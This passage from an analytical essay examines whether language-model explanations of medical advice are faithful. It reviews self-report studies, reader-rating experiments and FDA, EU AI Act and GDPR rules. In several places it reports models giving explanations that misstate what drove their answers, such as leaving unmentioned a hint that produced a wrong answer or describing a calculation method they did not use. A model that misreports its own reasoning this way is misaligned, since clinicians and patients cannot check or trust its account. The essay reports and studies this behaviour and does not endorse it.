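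In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of analysis to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, though not in medicine. They trained the models on the choices of 100 imaginary people, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each person was assigned random weights for five features of the options, and these weights never appeared in the training text. They then calculated the weights behind the models' new choices and asked the models to report them.

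The correlation between reported and calculated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Versions without the training couldn't guess the weights, so the trained models weren't relying on common sense. After the researchers also trained the trained models on correct reports for half of the imaginary people, the correlations for the other half rose to about 0.75.

These figures are similar to those for the US public choosing films and homes, but the preferences were artificial and the two papers calculated their correlations differently. The figures still suggest that researchers can teach a model to report its weights more accurately. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether training can also teach models to describe their internal workings. This training would not work for doctors, because nobody has a correct description of their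 brains' workings to teach them from. Ordinary teaching may still help them. Mehdizadeh (2011), in *Doctors' Clinical Decision Making*, found in interviews that doctors had limited insight into their own reasoning, but also that the few training programmes designed to increase this insight were effective.

A fair comparison would give doctors and a current chatbot the same cases and ask them the same questions. For the anticoagulant decision, researchers could vary stroke risk, falls, kidney function, living alone and the patient's own wishes, and show some cases twice to measure how consistent each doctor is. They could start a new conversation with the chatbot for every case. Both would explain some individual decisions before seeing a list of cues, to show which cues they leave out, and then rate how much every cue mattered. The researchers could also show the results to a second doctor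 and a second model, to test whether either could describe the weights just as well without having made the decisions.

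## Whether readers can check the advice, and what the law asks for

Most of the tests above require asking the same question many times with details changed. The woman with atrial fibrillation has only one reply, and if she shows it to her doctor, he has perhaps ten minutes to consider it. How much the explanation protects them depends on what people notice when they read one. At least one American rule already assumes that a clinician can check the basis of a computer's advice.

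### What laypeople and doctors notice

Afolabi and colleagues added a small study of human readers to their experiments on exam questions. They took 30 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice and had GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer each one briefly. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. The table shows some of the average ratings.

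| Quality (who rated it) | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy (physicians) | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness (physicians) | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Potential harm, lower is better (physicians) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Trustworthiness (laypeople) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Ease of understanding (laypeople) | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The physicians saw clear differences between the models, with a gap of 1.21 points on completeness, but the laypeople trusted all three about equally. The researchers capped the length of Claude's answers, which may explain part of the completeness gap.

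Laypeople tended to trust Gemini's more accurate answers more than its less accurate ones, with a correlation of 0.47 between lay trust and the physicians' accuracy ratings. The correlation was 0.12 for Claude and 0.03 for GPT-5. The ratings were noisy enough that even perfect underlying agreement would probably have produced a correlation of only about 0.5, so the Gemini result is about as strong as this study could have found. The other two are close to zero, though 30 posts are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

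For GPT-5, lay trust correlated much more strongly with the physicians' ratings of *logical consistency* (0.50) than with their ratings of accuracy. For the other two models, trust correlated about equally with both ratings, and the correlations for logical consistency were 0.45 for Gemini and 0.11 for Claude. Perhaps lay readers can sometimes tell whether an answer is logically consistent even when they can't tell whether it is true. If so, a fluent model will usually pass the only test they can apply. The GPT-5 answers that physicians considered more accurate were also harder for laypeople to understand.

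The paper presents the physicians' ratings as assessments of faithfulness, but a physician can't tell from one answer what produced it. The physicians looked for invented facts and for mistakes that a model had corrected without comment, and they flagged very few of either. When a hint produces an answer and the model doesn't mention the hint, as often happened in the same paper's hint experiment, even a careful doctor couldn't detect this from the text.

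### Confidence without accuracy

An explanation can also make people overestimate how well they understand a model. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions on general knowledge. The volunteers saw one question with GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of the first answer.

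When the volunteers saw explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but their figures are much better evidence that explanations make people more confident that they can predict it.

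Judging by the volunteers' written comments, explanations helped when GPT-4 stated a rule that also applied to the second question, but could mislead when they contained a persuasive detail that didn't determine the second answer. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

These results make the evidence from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* look less reassuring for doctors and patients. In that study, explanations removed between 11% and 36.5% of the predictors' errors, depending on the model being explained, but the predictors were language models. By the same measure, explanations removed about 5% of the volunteers' errors. Hong and Roth also tried language models as predictors. On the questions that people had also answered, the model's predictions matched people's predictions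 only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The comparison is rough because GPT-4 is an old model, none of the questions was medical, and the two studies chose their questions differently. A cardiologist might use an explanation about stroke risk better than a volunteer uses one about mail carriers, but someone would have to test that.

### Doctors shown a biased system

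In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* the best-known experiment on whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad AI system. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with sudden respiratory failure and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For some cases, the clinicians also saw a prediction from an AI system, which was not a language model. Half of the clinicians saw explanations with the predictions, as heat maps of the chest X-ray.

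The researchers had deliberately biased some of the predictions. One biased version, for instance, diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The heat maps for such predictions highlighted areas with little bearing on the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician could have noticed that something was wrong.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| Normal predictions | +2.9 points |
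| Normal predictions with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 points |
| Biased predictions with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference that was not statistically significant. The interval for that difference runs up to about 7 points, so the heat maps could have a useful benefit. But clinicians who saw biased predictions with explanations still did considerably worse than they did with no AI.

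A language model's explanation might work better than a heat map because it is in words. If the model wrote "she is 82, so this is pneumonia", most doctors would object. But the model might give a more convincing reason. In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, the models that followed hints to a wrong answer usually gave ordinary medical reasons for it, which would be harder to dismiss than a bright patch on the wrong part of an X-ray.

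### What the public gets from asking

The woman may have no doctor available when she reads the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) measured how well people manage in this position. The study used models from 2024. Each of the 1,298 UK adults who took part read one or two invented scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They had to decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

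The models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full scenario directly, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. All the groups were about equally good at choosing what to do, though most of their choices were wrong.

Some of the trouble came from what people told the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message left out necessary information. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

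The other problem was judging the reply. The models' replies included a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, yet many people left it out of their final answer. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were right, compared with 38.7% of the conditions people finally listed. Choosing among the suggestions had hardly improved the list.

The study didn't compare replies with and without reasons, so it can't show whether reasons would have helped people choose among the suggestions. One participant who was asked to justify a choice wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately held back a symptom and used it later to check the model's suggestions. The woman could use this sensible test too, by leaving out her falls, reading the advice, and then mentioning them.

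Newer models generate better questions and may do better with the public, but a high exam score or a test with simulated patients wouldn't show that they do. When Bean and colleagues used a language model to simulate patients, the simulated patients named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, and they did well on different scenarios than people did.

### The American rule on independent review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can count as one. Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The agency explains how it reads the exemption in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 29 January to replace a version only three weeks old. The guidance isn't binding, though companies have good reason to follow it. To be exempt, software must meet four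 conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's record, published studies or guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

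The guidance uses the woman's condition as an example. Software that takes a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation from her record and gives her doctor a prioritised list of treatments would meet the third condition, but software that issued a single directive generally would not. The FDA says it won't enforce its requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Doctors could reasonably disagree about whether an 82-year-old who has fallen four times has only one appropriate option. A clinical chatbot that only told her doctor to prescribe the anticoagulant might therefore lose the exemption, while one that ranked the alternatives could keep it.

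The fourth condition concerns explanation. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give the clinician several things in plain language:

- the purpose of the software, and the patients and professionals it is meant for
- the information it needs about the patient, and how good that information has to be
- how the developers built and validated it, including the data they relied on and the results of clinical studies
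- the sources behind a recommendation, such as a guideline with its date or version
- relevant facts about this patient, including anything missing or unexpected in her record

One of the agency's examples is software that lists treatments for kidney failure. It identifies the guidelines it uses, describes how the patient's details match their criteria, and reports any expected information that was missing. A reply like that would help the woman's doctor. If the software had no record of her kidney function, he would know to order the test.

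Most of these requirements are for checkable sources and a justification. A language model with retrieval can supply both, but its citations still don't reliably support its statements. A company that sells to clinicians could restrict its product to dated guidelines and have people check samples of its replies. The description of the data is harder to provide, because the developers of the leading models don't disclose what they trained them on.

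The guidance also comes close to calling for an account of how the software actually reached its recommendation. It says that clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. Ordinary software that adds points for age and earlier strokes can print the sum it used to get its answer, but a language model can print the same sum without having used it, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 when it had added the numbers another way. A developer could avoid the problem by having ordinary software calculate the score and using the language model only to put the result into sentences. When the model itself produces the recommendation, the evidence suggests that its account of the logic will often be incomplete, and a doctor could not tell when.

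The exemption gives a company a strong reason to show its software's reasoning, since software that qualifies doesn't count as a device and doesn't need the agency's clearance. In effect, the law accepts a clinician's review in place of the regulator's. London would probably have preferred the law to require a test of the software first and treat the explanation as an extra. Jabbour's results also raise a problem for the exemption, because the clinicians in her study saw an explanation and still followed the biased system.

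The FDA calls this danger *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. It addresses the problem mainly by regulating software used for urgent decisions, when a clinician has no time to think. For example, software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke may be exempt from regulation, but software that predicts one in the next 24 hours won't be. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the agency still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical. Jabbour's clinicians were answering a survey and had no patient waiting, so removing time pressure probably isn't enough to prevent automation bias.

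### Why software for patients is treated differently

Congress wrote the exemption for software that advises health care professionals. The FDA therefore says that software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, no matter how well it explains them. Adding a citation or a chain of thought to the woman's chatbot would not qualify it for the exemption.

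Studies of lay readers seem to support the distinction. Afolabi and colleagues found that laypeople barely distinguished between models that physicians rated quite differently, so an exemption based on a patient's own review would protect her very little. For a device, the natural question is whether it is safe and effective, and answering it requires evidence about performance rather than an explanation of each reply.

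In practice, she shouldn't assume that anyone at the FDA has examined her chatbot. The agency has separate policies for software used by patients, and under some of them it chooses not to enforce its requirements when it considers the risk low. Whether software is a device also depends on what its maker intends it for, and a company can argue that it sells a general assistant, even if people ask it about their hearts. That argument gets weaker when the company launches a health product. The 2026 guidance doesn't resolve the matter, and Covington lists consumer tools and AI among the subjects the guidance doesn't address.

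### Article 86 of the EU's AI Act

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people the right to an explanation from an organisation that has used a high-risk AI system to make a decision about them. The right applies if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree, and they consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain clearly what part the AI system played in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

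The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, apart from those for critical infrastructure. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Medical devices are in a different list, Annex I, as the law firm Cobalt notes in its summary of the Act's deadlines. So if a hospital's treatment software is a high-risk medical device, that does not by itself give a patient this right.

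Annex III does include a few uses close to medicine, including systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health care services, systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, and systems that set the price of health insurance. If a health authority refused someone home nursing based on an AI system's score, Article 86 could apply. The article wouldn't help the woman using the chatbot, because no organisation has made a decision about her.

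Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date originally set for most of the Act. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other Annex I products. The postponement covers three sections of Chapter III, and the amendment didn't change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

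It is doubtful whether anyone can use this right yet, because the postponed sections include the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk. In addition, under the European Union's transitional rule, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, the law gives a right to a patient whom an existing system sorted in December 2026 but obliges nobody to honour it. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

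Article 86 requires a truthful account of a decision, which is easier to give than a truthful account of a model. Suppose staff at the health authority refuse home nursing to anyone the system scores below 4 out of 10, and the applicant scored 3. The authority can accurately report the cutoff and her score from its records without knowing how the model produced the score. She would want to know why she scored 3, but the article doesn't specify how much of the model's computation the explanation must cover.

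If the authority asked a language model to write that part, the text would probably be clear and meaningful, but it might not be true. It might leave out the applicant's living conditions, for example, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually did in one of the tests by Matton and colleagues. In a decision about home nursing, that omission could hide the main element.

### The right of access under European data protection law

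The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older European law, comes closest to requiring a faithful account. It lets people ask an organisation what it does with their personal data. For certain automated decisions, Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result.

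The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to her data to reach that result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she couldn't follow either. If Dun & Bradstreet considered some of the information a trade secret, it had to show it to the authority or court dealing with the case, which would decide how much she could see.

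This ruling requires the company to give the actual basis of its decision, so a justification invented afterwards would not satisfy it. The company can't answer that a low income would have been a good reason to refuse her if it never used her income. Babic and colleagues, by contrast, would accept a decision supported by sound reasons, even if those reasons did not produce it. The court also wanted the basis to be intelligible, so a complete printout of the model's parameters would not satisfy the ruling either.

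The court also suggested that, to comply, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This is called a counterfactual explanation. A language model should not be trusted to write one unaided, because the models that Mayne and colleagues tested were usually wrong about the smallest change that would switch their answer.

An organisation can test whether particular details affected a model's decision by changing them and running the case again. A hospital that used a model to decide who gets a specialist appointment could rerun a refused patient's case with a higher blood pressure, or without the note that she lives alone, and report whether the decision changed. It would have to keep the exact model and prompt and run each version many times. That is a fair amount of work to explain one decision, but it is feasible when the decision matters.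 The explanation would be based on the model's behaviour, so the hospital wouldn't need the model to explain itself.

The ruling concerned credit, and the right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It doesn't apply when a doctor reads a model's advice and then makes up her own mind, though in Britain she would still have to tell the patient about material risks and reasonable alternatives. But in an earlier credit case, in 2023, the same court held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A court might likewise treat a model's recommendation as the decision if a clinic's staff approved nearly everything the model recommended.

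The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in summer 2026 that the Parliament and the member states were still negotiating them.

If the woman with atrial fibrillation lived in the EU, the ruling would probably not entitle her to an explanation of the chatbot's advice, because the decision about the drug is hers. She could still use the ordinary right of access to ask the company for her personal data, which should include the conversation if the company kept it. She couldn't learn from the transcript why the model recommended the anticoagulant, but her doctor could see what she had told the model, including whether she had mentioned the falls.
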